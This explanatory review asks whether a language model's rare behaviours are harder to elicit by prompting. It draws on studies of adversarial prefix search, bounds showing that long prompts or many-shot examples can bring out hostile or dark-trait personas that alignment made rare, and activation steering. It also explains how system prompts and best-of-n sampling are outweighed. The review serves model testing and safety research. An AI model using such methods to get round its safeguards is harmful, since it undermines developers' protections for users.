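# Does a behaviour's default frequency predict how easily a language model can be prompted into it?

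## The question, the measures and the rival explanations

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. If it is given the same request a thousand times, its replies will vary, but some features will appear in nearly all of them and others once or never. For example, an assistant asked for a recipe will almost always list the ingredients and hardly ever write in verse. The user can change that with one line of instruction. Researchers use the word "elicitation" to mean getting a model to show a behaviour by changing its input.

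A behaviour's default frequency is how often a model shows it on ordinary prompts that do not ask for it. This section asks whether that frequency predicts how much prompting is needed to elicit the behaviour. The answer matters to people who test models before release. If rare behaviours are also hard to elicit, one that never appeared in testing is unlikely to appear because a user phrased a request oddly, but if rarity and difficulty are largely unrelated, a clean test record is weak reassurance. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, point out that a released model receives more requests, and more varied ones, than it did in testing, so a behaviour too rare to show up in tests can still occur after release.

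### How a model produces a reply

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. It does so by giving every possible next word a probability. Their example is the phrase "so long and thanks for". With a toy vocabulary of four words, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the software draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the phrase and runs the model again on the longer phrase. Repeating this yields a whole reply. The random drawing is sampling, and one finished reply is a sample. (Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the difference rarely matters for what follows.)

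A setting called temperature changes how often a model picks unlikely words. The network produces a raw score for each word, and the software divides the scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 when the temperature falls from 1 to 0.5, and to 0.95 at a temperature of 0.1. Lowering the temperature proportionally reduces the probabilities of the rarest words the most. If there are only two possible words, halving the temperature squares the odds between them, so a word with a chance of one in a thousand drops to about one in a million. A default frequency therefore means little without the temperature at which it was measured. Users cannot always choose the temperature. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model ignores any temperature a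 user sends.

A prompt is the text that a language model continues. The model can answer a question because an answer is a probable continuation of it. A prompt does not change the model's weights, which are the numbers in the network that training has set. It changes only the context from which the model computes its probabilities. Companies that offer assistants usually put their own text, the system prompt, before the user's words. The system prompt sets a role and a tone, and the user normally does not see it. Jurafsky and Martin note that the one for Anthropic's Claude runs to thousands of tokens. The default behaviour of a commercial assistant is therefore usually behaviour under a prompt that the company wrote.

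Language models are trained in two stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, developers have the model predict the next word across billions of words of text, mostly from the web, and adjust its weights when the prediction is off. This produces a base model, which continues documents and has no particular tendency to be helpful. Jurafsky and Martin describe an early model that, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, replied with another request of the same kind. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Their textbook divides it into three parts. In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples of instructions with good responses. Preference alignment raises the probability of responses that people or other models chose and lowers the probability of those they rejected. The third part is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers,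 such as mathematics.

A behaviour can thus be rare for different reasons. The pretraining text may contain few examples of it, or the text may contain many and the base model may have produced the behaviour freely until preference alignment made it rare. Prompts may not work equally well in both cases.

### What "frequency" can refer to

Suppose an assistant ends its reply with a question about the weather. Someone who calls this behaviour rare could mean any of four quantities.

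The probability of a next word depends on the exact text before it, whereas a behaviour can appear in a great many different texts. The word "weather" may be quite probable after "And how is the", although few replies contain that phrase. Multiplying the probabilities of all the words in a reply gives the probability of that exact reply, which shrinks quickly with length. A reply of 100 words, each with a probability of one half, has a probability below one in 10<sup>30</sup>. Every individual reply is improbable in this sense, including those that show the most ordinary behaviour.

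The rate of a behaviour on one prompt is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies that show it, which is how Xun and colleagues define a behaviour's probability for a fixed prompt. In practice, researchers estimate it by sampling replies and counting, but they can't measure rates too low to show up in the sample. If 1,000 samples contain no weather question, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000 by the usual 95 per cent bound, or as low as one in a billion.

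The average rate over many prompts is another separate measure, and it can hide very large differences between prompts. Suppose the assistant asks about the weather in one reply out of 20 on travel questions, which make up one prompt in a hundred, and in one reply out of 2,000 on everything else. Its average rate is then about one in 1,000, which is not its rate on either kind of prompt.

Last, a behaviour's frequency in the training data can differ from its default frequency in the assistant. Letters and chat logs may be full of questions about the weather, but post-training on brisk, businesslike replies may have made the assistant rarely ask them. Outsiders cannot count how often a behaviour appears in a commercial model's training data, because the companies do not disclose how they train their models.

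Default frequency is how often a model shows a behaviour on ordinary prompts. Some experiments measure it on a single prompt, and others average over many. Sometimes the only figures available are next-word probabilities or counts in training data, but these can substitute for default frequency only if there is some reason to think they correlate with it.

### What "difficulty" can refer to

The simplest measure of elicitation difficulty is the success rate under a fixed instruction. The experimenter asks for each behaviour in the same way and records the share of replies that comply. Work on personas and opinions uses a related measure, steerability, which is how far prompting moves a model towards a requested character or view. Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, use another variant, which they call cued success, for puzzles with several correct answers. They add facts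 until only one answer remains valid, then record the share of replies that give it.

An experimenter can also fix a target, such as half of the replies showing the behaviour, and lengthen the prompt until the model reaches it. The measure is then the number of words or in-context examples needed (in-context examples, also called shots, are demonstrations of the behaviour placed in the prompt).

Neither measure includes the effort of finding a prompt that works. A search program may have to try thousands of candidates to find one, even if that prompt is a short sentence that succeeds nearly every time. Xun and colleagues separately record how often a method produces the behaviour, how much computing each reply takes, and how much computing went into building the method, which they call construction cost.

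The weather question shows, with made-up numbers, how far these measures can diverge. Told to end with a question about the weather, the assistant does so in 99 replies out of 100, so by success rate the behaviour is very easy to elicit. With example conversations and no instruction, it takes 40 examples before half of the replies end that way. To find an innocent-looking message that never mentions the weather but still produces the question half the time, a tester has to search through 20,000 candidates. The model and the default frequency are the same in all three cases, and only the kind of prompt allowed differs. A claim that rare behaviours are "hard to elicit" is therefore ambiguous until someone specifies the kind of prompt.

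*BLOOM-WILT* (2026), a paper on automated auditing, counts how many ordinary samples it takes to match the score of a single sample from a model that the auditor has steered towards a behaviour. This is a sensible way to evaluate a steering method, but it does not test whether default frequency predicts how easily a model can be prompted into a behaviour. The number of ordinary samples needed to see a behaviour follows arithmetically from its frequency. A behaviour with a rate of one in 1,000 takes 1,000 samples on average to appear once. Rarer behaviours would therefore need more samples however easy they were to prompt.

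### Three explanations

On the competition account, common behaviours hold back rare ones. The probabilities of all possible replies add up to one, so a weather question can become more likely only if other endings become less likely, and a prompt must raise a rarer behaviour's probability by more to reach a given level. If this is right, then when two behaviours get the same kind and amount of prompting, the one that was rarer by default should remain rarer. Training that makes a behaviour rarer, and changes nothing else, should also increase the prompting it needs. It would count against the account if behaviours whose default frequencies differ a thousandfold became equally frequent under the same modest prompts, or if training changed a behaviour's frequency but not the prompting it required.

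On the prompt-conditioned account, each prompt calls up its own distribution of behaviour, and the default distribution is merely the one that ordinary prompts happen to call up. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) gave an influential mathematical version of the idea. It supposes that texts depend on a hidden concept, something like the kind of document they belong to, and that the model's output given a prompt is a weighted mixture:

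p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt), summed over all concepts.

(The paper uses an integral instead of this sum.) As a prompt supplies more examples, the weight p(concept | prompt) can concentrate on the one concept the examples share, and the other concepts drop out of the mixture. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) present a related view in terms of characters. During pretraining a model learns to simulate many personas, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits then largely determine what users see. The three credit this view to earlier writers, going back to 2022. They describe a prompt as conditioning the model's predictions in the ordinary sense of probability theory, as in the chance of rain given a falling barometer.

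If the strong form of this account is right, knowing a behaviour's default frequency should not improve a forecast of whether a given prompt will elicit it. How behaviours rank by frequency under one prompt should not predict how they rank under another. If the ranking persisted across many prompts, including ones that ask for the behaviours outright, that would be strong evidence against the account.

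The capability account holds that how hard a behaviour is to elicit depends on how well the model can perform it, not on how often it occurs by default. Hou and Tang draw the relevant distinction when they ask whether the answers that a model seldom gives are "lost" or "merely not preferred". If a model can write a question about the weather but seldom does, it has not lost the ability. The account predicts that behaviours a model performs equally well are equally easy to elicit, however much their default frequencies differ, and that the failures will mostly be botched attempts. It would be wrong, or at least badly incomplete, if a model performed two behaviours flawlessly on request but weaker prompts elicited the more common one far more easily.

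Testing this account takes care because success under prompting is also the usual evidence of capability, and using the same number to measure both proves nothing. Cued success partly avoids this problem, but, as Hou and Tang acknowledge, the added facts change the puzzle and make it easier.

Capability and frequency can also share a cause. A model gets less practice at behaviours that are rare in its training text, so a behaviour may be both rare by default and poorly learned for the same reason. A correlation between rarity and difficulty alone therefore fits the competition account and the capability account equally well. The informative cases are behaviours that are rare but trivially easy to perform, like the weather question, and behaviours that a model attempts all the time but often gets wrong, as a small model might with long multiplication.

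### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds are a better scale than percentages for comparing these accounts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) defines the odds of a hypothesis as its probability divided by the probability of its negation, so a horse with odds of 7 to 5 has 7 chances in 12 of winning. With odds, Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, is a single multiplication. The new odds are the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. In the encyclopedia's example, a randomly chosen American had about a 0.9 per cent chance of dying in the year 2000. Learning that the person was 75 or older multiplies the odds by about ten, which raises the chance to about 8 per cent.

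Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition, and Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online explainer, recommends this form because it makes the strength of evidence a quantity one can add up. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, apply it to language models. The hypothesis is that a target persona is in play, the alternative is everything else the model might do, and the evidence is the prompt. For behaviours in general the rule reads:

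new log odds = old log odds + strength of the prompt's evidence.

Suppose the weather question appears in 1 of every 1,000 replies. Its odds are 1 to 999, so its log odds (base 10) are very nearly −3. A system prompt that encourages small talk might multiply the odds by 100, which raises the log odds from −3 to −1. The odds are then 100 to 999, and the question appears in about 9 per cent of replies. An outright instruction might instead multiply the original odds by 100,000, which raises the log odds from −3 to +2, and the question appears in about 99 per cent of replies.

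The same two prompts have very different effects on behaviours that start elsewhere:

| Default frequency | Prompt multiplies the odds by 100 | Prompt multiplies the odds by 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 99% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 50% |

Under the weak prompt, a behaviour that starts at one in ten ends up ten times as common as one that starts at one in 1,000. Under the strong prompt, the difference between them is barely noticeable. So even if the competition account is true, default frequency can matter a great deal under weak prompts and very little under strong ones in the same model. An experiment that uses only explicit instructions and finds that rare and common behaviours succeed alike does not refute that account, because both success rates may be too close to 100 per cent to show a difference. Distinguishing 99 per cent from 99.99 per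 cent also takes many samples. In 1,000 samples, one expects ten failures at the first rate and most likely none at the second. Whether a prompt counts as strong also depends on the default frequency, since the prompt that makes a one-in-1,000 behaviour almost certain only brings a one-in-100,000 behaviour up to an even chance (bottom row).

The rule is always true as arithmetic, because one can divide a behaviour's new odds by its old odds and call the result the strength of the prompt's evidence. It becomes a testable claim about models only when that strength is determined independently, for instance by a formula based on the number of examples, like the one Bigelow and colleagues fit, or by assuming that one prompt format carries equal evidence for every behaviour. The competition account needs an assumption of this sort. The equation is also compatible with the rival prompt-conditioned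 account, in which the strength varies so widely between prompts and behaviours that the starting odds no longer help predict the result. For example, an instruction that names a behaviour might carry enormous evidence for that behaviour, however rare it was by default, and none for any other.

The odds describe only whether the model attempts the behaviour, and capability is a separate factor. The probability of success is the probability of an attempt times the probability that an attempt succeeds. If the weather question also had to be exactly seventeen syllables long, and the model got the count right in three out of ten attempts, a prompt that only made the request clearer could not raise the success rate above 30 per cent.

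## Forcing an unlikely next word

The smallest behaviour a language model can show is a single word, and the model's next-word probabilities give that word's default frequency after a given passage. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) used these probabilities in an early direct test of whether unlikely outputs take more prompting. They chose a target word for each of a set of Wikipedia passages, then searched for a short prefix, text placed before the passage, that would make the target the most likely next word.

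Suppose the passage is "The ship left the harbour at". A model might rank "dawn" first and "purple" 40,000th. The experimenter has to find a prefix of at most ten tokens that makes the model rank "purple" first, without changing the passage or adding anything after it.

### Reachable sets and controllability

The terms for this come from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering systems such as aircraft and power grids. A passage's reachable set contains every output that some prefix can make the model produce after it. Bhargava and colleagues write R<sup>k</sup>(x) for the reachable set of a passage x when prefixes may have at most k tokens. A model is k-ε controllable on a collection of passages x and targets y if

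Pr(y is not in R<sup>k</sup>(x)) ≤ ε.

In other words, prefixes of k tokens or fewer fail for at most a fraction ε of the targets. For example, if prefixes of up to ten tokens work for 97 of 100 targets, k is 10 and ε is 0.03.

The experiments use a temperature of zero, at which a model always outputs its most likely word, so each result is a yes or no. But a word with a probability of only 10 per cent can be the most likely if every other word has less, so a word that counts as reached might still be uncommon at an ordinary temperature.

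A few months earlier, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) had analysed controllability mathematically in *Taming AI Bots*. They define a meaning as a class of sentences that count as equivalent, and conclude that a well-trained model can reach any meaning "albeit with small probability". That is a weak property, since at ordinary temperatures nearly every sentence has some probability above zero without any prompting. They therefore define controllability as reaching a meaning almost certainly, and argue that models are controllable in this sense if only meaningful sentences are considered. Bhargava and colleagues drop that restriction, so their prefixes can be gibberish.

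### Results for three groups of target words

The models were Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, base models with 7 or 40 billion weights. The passages were 8 to 32 tokens long and came from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The experiments used two automated search methods, greedy back-generation and greedy coordinate gradient, to find prefixes of up to ten tokens. The table gives the share of targets for which these methods found a prefix that worked.

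| Target word | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word that came next in the article | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the model's 75 likeliest next words | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| A word drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

The top row uses 5,000 pairs of passage and target for each of the smaller models and 500 for Falcon-40b. The middle row uses 1,875 pairs for the smaller models. These come from only 25 passages with 75 targets each (10 passages for Falcon-40b), so a few unusual passages could shift the result. The bottom row uses 616 pairs.

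Among the words from the whole vocabulary that the search reached, prefix length was almost unrelated to the word's original rank. Some of the least likely words became the most likely next word after a prefix of four tokens or fewer. Bhargava and colleagues infer that whether a word can be reached depends on far more than its prior probability. Taken at face value, this counts against the competition account, under which a lower-ranked word should need a longer prefix.

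### The words that the search did not reach

The flat relation between rank and prefix length covers only the successes and leaves out the failures, which made up more than half of the sample. Suppose half of all rare words need a prefix of one to ten tokens and the other half need thirty. With a limit of ten tokens, a graph of the successes would look flat, even though rare words need much longer prefixes on average than common ones.

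The sample also contains hardly any common words. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so 616 uniform random draws should include fewer than one word from the top 75. The flat relation was therefore found among rare words and still rarer ones. The rows of the table do compare common words with rare ones, and across them the success rate on Falcon-7b falls from 89 to 46 per cent, which is the direction the competition account predicts.

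The paper's Appendix D plots prefix length against the target word's original log probability, which predicts length poorly. But words that were fairly probable to begin with never needed the longest prefixes, a pattern Bhargava and colleagues call an "exclusion zone". A high default probability seems to guarantee a short prefix, while a low one can go with a short or a long prefix. The appendix does not break the failures down by rank, though that breakdown would be the most useful figure to have. If Falcon-7b's success rate were about 46 per cent at both rank 1,000 and rank 60,000, default frequency would hardly matter among unlikely words. If the success rate fell steadily between those ranks, that would support the competition account.

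A failed search also does not prove that a word is unreachable. The search tried every possible prefix only at a length of one token. At ten tokens it tested about 26,000 of roughly 10<sup>48</sup> candidates. For the article's own next words and for the 75 most likely words, the share of targets not yet reached fell by a roughly constant factor with each added token, so allowing 12 tokens would probably have reached more of them. All the percentages in the table are therefore lower bounds. If difficulty means the amount of search needed, however, the failures are still evidence of difficulty, because the same amount of search found prefixes for far fewer of the words drawn from the whole vocabulary.

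The capability account could also explain the drop to 46 per cent. Tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary include word fragments and odd symbols that the model may rarely have seen in training and may never have learned to produce well. These tokens are rare in any context, while "purple" is unlikely only after the passage about the ship. The experiment does not separate these cases. A better test would use targets that are common in English but very improbable after the given passage.

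### A limit on one layer of the network

Bhargava and colleagues recorded which prefixes worked, not what changed inside the models when they did. They did prove a theorem about self-attention, the part of the network in which tokens exchange information. A self-attention layer turns each token's vector (a list of numbers) into a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens it can see. The theorem fixes the passage, lets the experimenter choose k prefix vectors up to a certain size, and gives a condition under which no choice produces the desired output. The output is unreachable if, at any position i in the passage,

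‖Y<sub>⊥</sub><sup>i</sup>‖ > k γ<sub>i</sub>, with γ<sub>i</sub> = e<sup>α</sup> σ<sub>v</sub> M<sub>u</sub> / g<sub>i</sub> and α = σ<sub>q</sub> σ<sub>key</sub> M<sub>u</sub> M<sub>x</sub> / √d<sub>key</sub>.

Here Y<sub>⊥</sub><sup>i</sup> is the part of the layer's no-prefix output that is perpendicular to the desired output. M<sub>u</sub> and M<sub>x</sub> are the sizes of the largest prefix and passage vectors. The three σ terms are the most that the layer's weight matrices can stretch a vector, d<sub>key</sub> is the number of dimensions in the vectors the layer uses to compare tokens, and g<sub>i</sub> measures how strongly position i attends to the passage itself. The passage produces the perpendicular part, which the prefix has to cancel. The bound on how much the prefix can cancel grows in proportion to its number of tokens.

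The self-attention theorem resembles the competition account in that an output further from the default one needs a longer prefix. But its formula uses the distance between vectors in one layer and contains no probabilities, whereas a theorem by Wolf and colleagues on prompt length starts from a behaviour's default probability. The self-attention theorem can show that a prefix is too short, but not that a longer one will succeed. Its bound can also be very loose. Because α is in an exponent, a value of 10 multiplies the threshold by about 22,000, and the condition may then exclude almost nothing.

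Nor does a limit on one layer carry over to the whole network. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, asked whether some input exists for every output. For attention alone the answer is no for a substantial range of weights. In most current models, however, each attention layer sits inside a block of the form

g(x) = f(LN(x)) + x,

where LN rescales the input to a limited size and f is the layer. Because f only ever receives inputs of limited size, its contribution is limited too, and one can always choose an x that makes up the difference between that contribution and the target. With this method they got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to output a 37-word sentence from a newspaper article published years after its training.

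The proof requires that all the input vectors can be chosen freely, at any size, whereas a user can only type tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Jiang and Haghtalab say that it does not apply directly to attacks by prompt. The proof also treats probable and improbable outputs alike and does not measure how hard either is to reach, so it does not show how frequency relates to difficulty.

### From single words to whole texts

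When the target is a single word, prefixes vastly outnumber targets, since there are about 10<sup>48</sup> ten-token prefixes and only 65,536 words. Longer targets can outnumber the prefixes. At temperature zero each prompt yields exactly one reply, so ten-token prompts can produce at most 10<sup>48</sup> of the roughly 10<sup>96</sup> possible 20-token texts, which is a tiny fraction. The texts they can produce are probably mostly ones to which the model already assigns a fairly high probability.

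In experiments, models were generally harder to prompt into producing text they found less predictable. Cherepanova and Zou (2024), in *Talking Nonsense*, succeeded less often with collections of less predictable texts, and less than 3 per cent of the time with random strings, but saw no clear trend across individual texts. Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, looked for the shortest prompt that produces a given text exactly. They found prompts shorter than the text itself for many famous quotations, but not for text that appeared online after the model's training. In one example, a system prompt forbidding famous quotations stopped Llama-2-7B-chat from giving any, but adding a few tokens still produced the same quotation as before. The instruction had changed the default behaviour without making the quotation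 hard to elicit, but this is only one example and may not generalise.

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest evidence that improbable text is harder to get a model to produce, in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. For each text, they trained a single input vector to use in place of a prompt made of words, leaving the model's weights unchanged, until the model reproduced the text from that vector. Llama-3.1-8B reproduced up to 1,568 tokens of a book but only 792 tokens of randomly chosen words.

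The difference nearly disappears when measured in bits. A text with a probability of one in 2<sup>n</sup> has n bits of improbability, and one vector removed about 4,900 bits for books and 4,500 for random words. The model reproduced texts with fewer bits than its limit and failed on those with more, and adding vectors raised the limit almost in proportion. This closely resembles the log-odds rule, with each vector adding a roughly fixed amount of evidence. Whether the model could have seen a text in training made little difference, since stories published after its training gave almost the same figures as old books. *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?* (2026) repeats the exercise with one to five vectors and also finds natural text easier than random tokens, probably because its structure leaves less information to store.

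A typed token carries at most 17 bits in Llama's vocabulary, and a trained vector can hold far more, so these limits do not translate into lengths of ordinary prompts. They do suggest why single words behave differently. A word with a probability of one in a billion has only 30 bits of improbability, and ten tokens could in principle carry much more than that. Falcon-7b's failures therefore probably have another cause, such as a weak search or poorly learned tokens.

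### Ordinary requests for a style or a length

All of these experiments optimise the input for one exact output. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, instead used requests a person might type and measured properties of whole replies. In their main experiment, they asked the model for a story with a given formality between 0 and 1, scored the result with a separate program, and told the model whether it had been too formal or too informal. They repeated this for up to five turns.

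Without examples in the prompt, none of three small models (SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B) could cover the whole range of formality, and all three leaned towards formal text. With five examples, the Qwen and Gemma models covered it by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still did not. Feedback often made a model overshoot the requested value rather than settle on it. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) sets out a programme that relies on feedback to correct a model's behaviour while it runs, without retraining. Overshooting is a problem for that programme, at least when the feedback consists of words.

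The lean towards formality could be a default that makes other levels of formality less likely, as in the competition account. But Cheng and colleagues did not measure how often each level occurs without a request, and some of their results fit the capability account better. Larger Qwen models covered more of the range, and Gemma3-4B did very well when asked for an even or odd number or a string of a given length. Hitting a formality of 0.3 also takes skill, because the model must judge formality finely. Even the 14-billion-weight Qwen model, given one request and no examples, missed the target by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for random guessing.

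"Unreachable" has a weaker meaning in this work than in Bhargava and colleagues'. The experimenter draws requests from a chosen collection, sorts the replies into N categories and takes at least

m = max(N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p))

samples. With confidence 1 − δ, any category that never appears then has a probability below p. For ten categories, 95 per cent confidence and a p of 1 per cent, that takes 528 samples. An absent category is rare under that collection of requests, but a different request might still produce it easily. Cheng and colleagues checked by hand that some input does yield the extreme formality values, including ones that their standard requests failed to obtain.

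## Counting the examples needed to change a model's persona

A persona can appear in many different replies, so the target is no longer one word or one exact text. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that a long enough prompt can bring out a persona that a model almost never shows. It also calculates a sufficient prompt length from the persona's rarity, which makes the competition account quantitative.

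### A bound on the length of the prompt

Wolf and colleagues give every sentence a score from −1 to +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness. A model's behaviour expectation is the average score of the sentences it produces, and the whole framework goes by the name of behaviour expectation bounds. They then write the model's distribution over texts as a mixture of two components:

P(text) = w × P<sub>−</sub>(text) + (1 − w) × P<sub>+</sub>(text).

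Suppose a model is a mixture of two components, P<sub>−</sub>, which produces mostly rude text, and P<sub>+</sub>, which produces mostly courteous text. The weight w is the rude component's share of the mixture before any prompt. This assumes very little, since one could sort the sources of the model's training text into two piles and get a component from each.

Before any prompt, the odds of the rude component are w/(1 − w). By Bayes' rule in its log-odds form, each sentence of the prompt then adds one term:

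log odds after n sentences = log(w/(1 − w)) + r<sub>1</sub> + r<sub>2</sub> + … + r<sub>n</sub>.

Each r is the logarithm of how many times more likely the rude component is than the courteous one to produce that sentence, given the sentences before it. (All logarithms in this section are natural.) If the r values average at least β, n sentences add at least nβ, so the number of sentences needed grows with the logarithm of the rude component's rarity.

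If a rude component starts with a weight of 1 in 10,000 and each sentence adds 0.5 to its log odds, the log odds start at −9.2 and reach zero, which is even odds, after about 18 sentences. The component's share is 1.5 per cent after 10 sentences, 45 per cent after 18 and 98 per cent after 26, so a tester who stopped at 10 would have seen almost no rudeness. A component ten times rarer would need only four or five more sentences to reach even odds.

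The theorem itself states that a prompt of

(1/β) × (log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

sentences is enough to bring the model's average score below c + ε, where c is a negative number that the rude component's own average score never exceeds. In the example, with ε set to 0.1, that is 26 sentences.

The theorem makes two substantial assumptions, that the rude component stays rude whatever the prompt and that the two components stay distinguishable however long the text gets. Wolf and colleagues measure distinguishability by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here is the average of r over sentences drawn from the rude component, and they require it to stay above β. Their proof builds the prompt by drawing sentences from the rude component, but an ordinary user has no access to that component.

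The formula also gives only an upper bound. It guarantees that some prompt of that length works, but a much shorter one may work too, so a higher bound for a rarer behaviour does not prove that it needs a longer prompt. β can also differ from one behaviour to another. A component with a weight of one in a million and a β of 2 reaches even odds after about seven sentences, well before the component in the example, which is a hundred times more common. Wolf and colleagues note that a less probable behaviour may need a shorter prompt if it is more distinguishable.

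The same calculation applies to some common safeguards. A courteous system prompt counts as evidence for the courteous component, so a longer one takes proportionally more text to overcome. The model's own courteous replies in a conversation have the same effect. If the developer samples n replies at each turn and shows the user only the best-behaved one, the bound rises by log(n)/β, which is about nine sentences for 100 replies in the example.

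### Estimates from Llama 2

To find realistic values for w and β, Wolf and colleagues studied Meta's assistant model Llama 2 13B chat. They could not extract a badly behaved component from it, so they trained a copy of the model on statements expressing a given attitude and used the copy as a stand-in. They did this for two attitudes, disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, using statements from a collection that Perez and colleagues published in 2022. They then had each copy write prompts and measured how closely the original model's continuations matched the copy's as the prompts got longer.

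Estimates of log(1/w) ranged from 18 to 30, and estimates of β from 5 to 20. For disagreeableness, dividing log(1/w) by β gave a prediction that the model's replies would change after three sentences of prompting, which was close to the observed number. Putting an aligning prompt first delayed the change by about one sentence.

Taken literally, log(1/w) values of 18 and 30 correspond to weights of one in 66 million and one in ten trillion. These values come from the divergence between the copy and the original model over eight-token continuations, not from a count of disagreeable replies. The divergence equals log(1/w) only if the two components never produce the same text. The copy also had its own wording and layout, which the original model would seldom produce, so the estimates may reflect how rare that style is, as well as how rare the attitude is.

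Layout turned out to matter a great deal. When line breaks separated the statements in a prompt, the chat model went on giving well-behaved replies, and Wolf and colleagues could use it as their example of the good component. When the statements were in the format of conversational turns, the model took on the attitude. Its default behaviour was the same in both cases, so default frequency cannot explain the difference, whereas the prompt-conditioned account allows for it easily. (The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because a separately trained copy wrote each set of prompts.)

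Wolf and colleagues repeated the experiment on the corresponding base model. It began to produce the unwanted attitudes after a single sentence, when the chat model was still producing none, but its estimated β was about a fifth of the chat model's. They conjecture that preference training makes a bad behaviour both rarer and more distinguishable. With made-up numbers, a behaviour with a weight of 1 in 100 and a β of 1 reaches even odds after 4.6 sentences. If training makes it a million times rarer, with a weight of 1 in 100 million, but raises β to 5, it reaches even odds after 3.7 sentences, which makes it slightly easier to prompt.

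### Five personas and up to 128 examples

Bigelow and colleagues measured the whole curve from a persona's default frequency to its adoption, in a paper first released in 2025 and revised in March 2026. They used five sets of 1,000 questions from the same collection by Perez and colleagues, one each for psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each is a yes-or-no question about whether the model would say a given statement. The persona's answer is yes to half of the questions and no to the rest, so a model cannot match the persona by always agreeing.

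The prompts contained between 0 and 128 in-context examples, each a question with the persona's answer, followed by a new question. For each of 25 prompt lengths, Bigelow and colleagues drew 100 random sequences of examples. They read the probability of the persona's answer from the model's next-word probabilities instead of sampling answers and counting them. Most of the results come from the assistant version of Llama-3.1-8B, with checks on Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B.

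The default frequency in this experiment is the probability of the persona's answer when the prompt contains no examples. It differs from how often a model volunteers such opinions. A model may agree with a bleak statement about life one time in 50 when asked, but answer millions of recipe requests without mentioning the subject.

Bigelow and colleagues chose personas that the models seldom match by default but can match almost perfectly within 128 examples. This makes the competition account easier to test, because answering yes or no takes no skill, so differences in capability should hardly matter. It also excludes the personas that are hardest to elicit, which 128 examples would fail to bring out.

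As the number of examples increased, the probability of the persona's answer barely changed at first, then rose steeply and levelled off near 100 per cent. Anil and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern using prompts with very many examples.

### Steering the model's activations

Bigelow and colleagues also used activation steering to change the models' behaviour without changing the prompt. Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers for each token, called its activations. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to these numbers while the model is running.

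To build the steering vector, the experimenters paired questions with either the persona's answer or the opposite answer, and recorded the activations at the last token of each pair. The vector is the average for the persona's answers minus the average for the opposite answers. If each token had only two activations instead of thousands, the averages might be (3, 1) and (1, 2), and the steering vector d would be (2, −1). The experimenters multiplied d by a magnitude m and added the result to the activations at one layer. An m of 0.5 adds (1, −0.5), and a negative m pushes the model away from the persona. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering worked best at layer 12.

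The argument that this changes the log odds by a fixed amount depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a network encodes a concept as a direction in its activation space. If the hypothesis holds, the log odds of the persona equal a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Suppose the weights in the toy example are 0.8 and −0.4. Adding the vector (2, −1) then raises the log odds by 0.8 × 2 + (−0.4) × (−1) = 2, whatever the activations were before. Adding m times the vector raises them by 2m. In general, the increase is a·m, where a measures how strongly the vector affects the persona.

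If steering raises a behaviour's odds by an amount that does not depend on the prompt, it has the same effect on those odds as a higher default frequency. Bigelow and colleagues therefore treat steering as a shift in the prior odds and the examples in the prompt as evidence.

### The number of examples at which the persona takes over

If every example provided the same amount of evidence, N examples would add an amount proportional to N to the log odds. Earlier studies found that additional examples have less and less effect, so Bigelow and colleagues make the n-th example's contribution proportional to 1/n<sup>α</sup>, with α between 0 and 1. These contributions sum to approximately γN<sup>1−α</sup>, where γ sets the strength of the evidence. With an α of 0.5 and a γ of 1, the first example adds 1 to the log odds and the hundredth adds only 0.05. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues allow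 for a similar decline by making their two components less distinguishable as the text gets longer.

Steering, default odds and examples then add up to

log odds = a·m + b + γN<sup>1−α</sup>,

where b is the log odds with no steering and no examples. The persona's answer becomes the more likely one when the log odds pass zero. Setting the left side to zero and solving for N gives the crossover point:

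N* = [−(a·m + b)/γ]<sup>1/(1−α)</sup>.

(One equation in the paper has the opposite sign, which does not fit with its final model or its crossover formula.)

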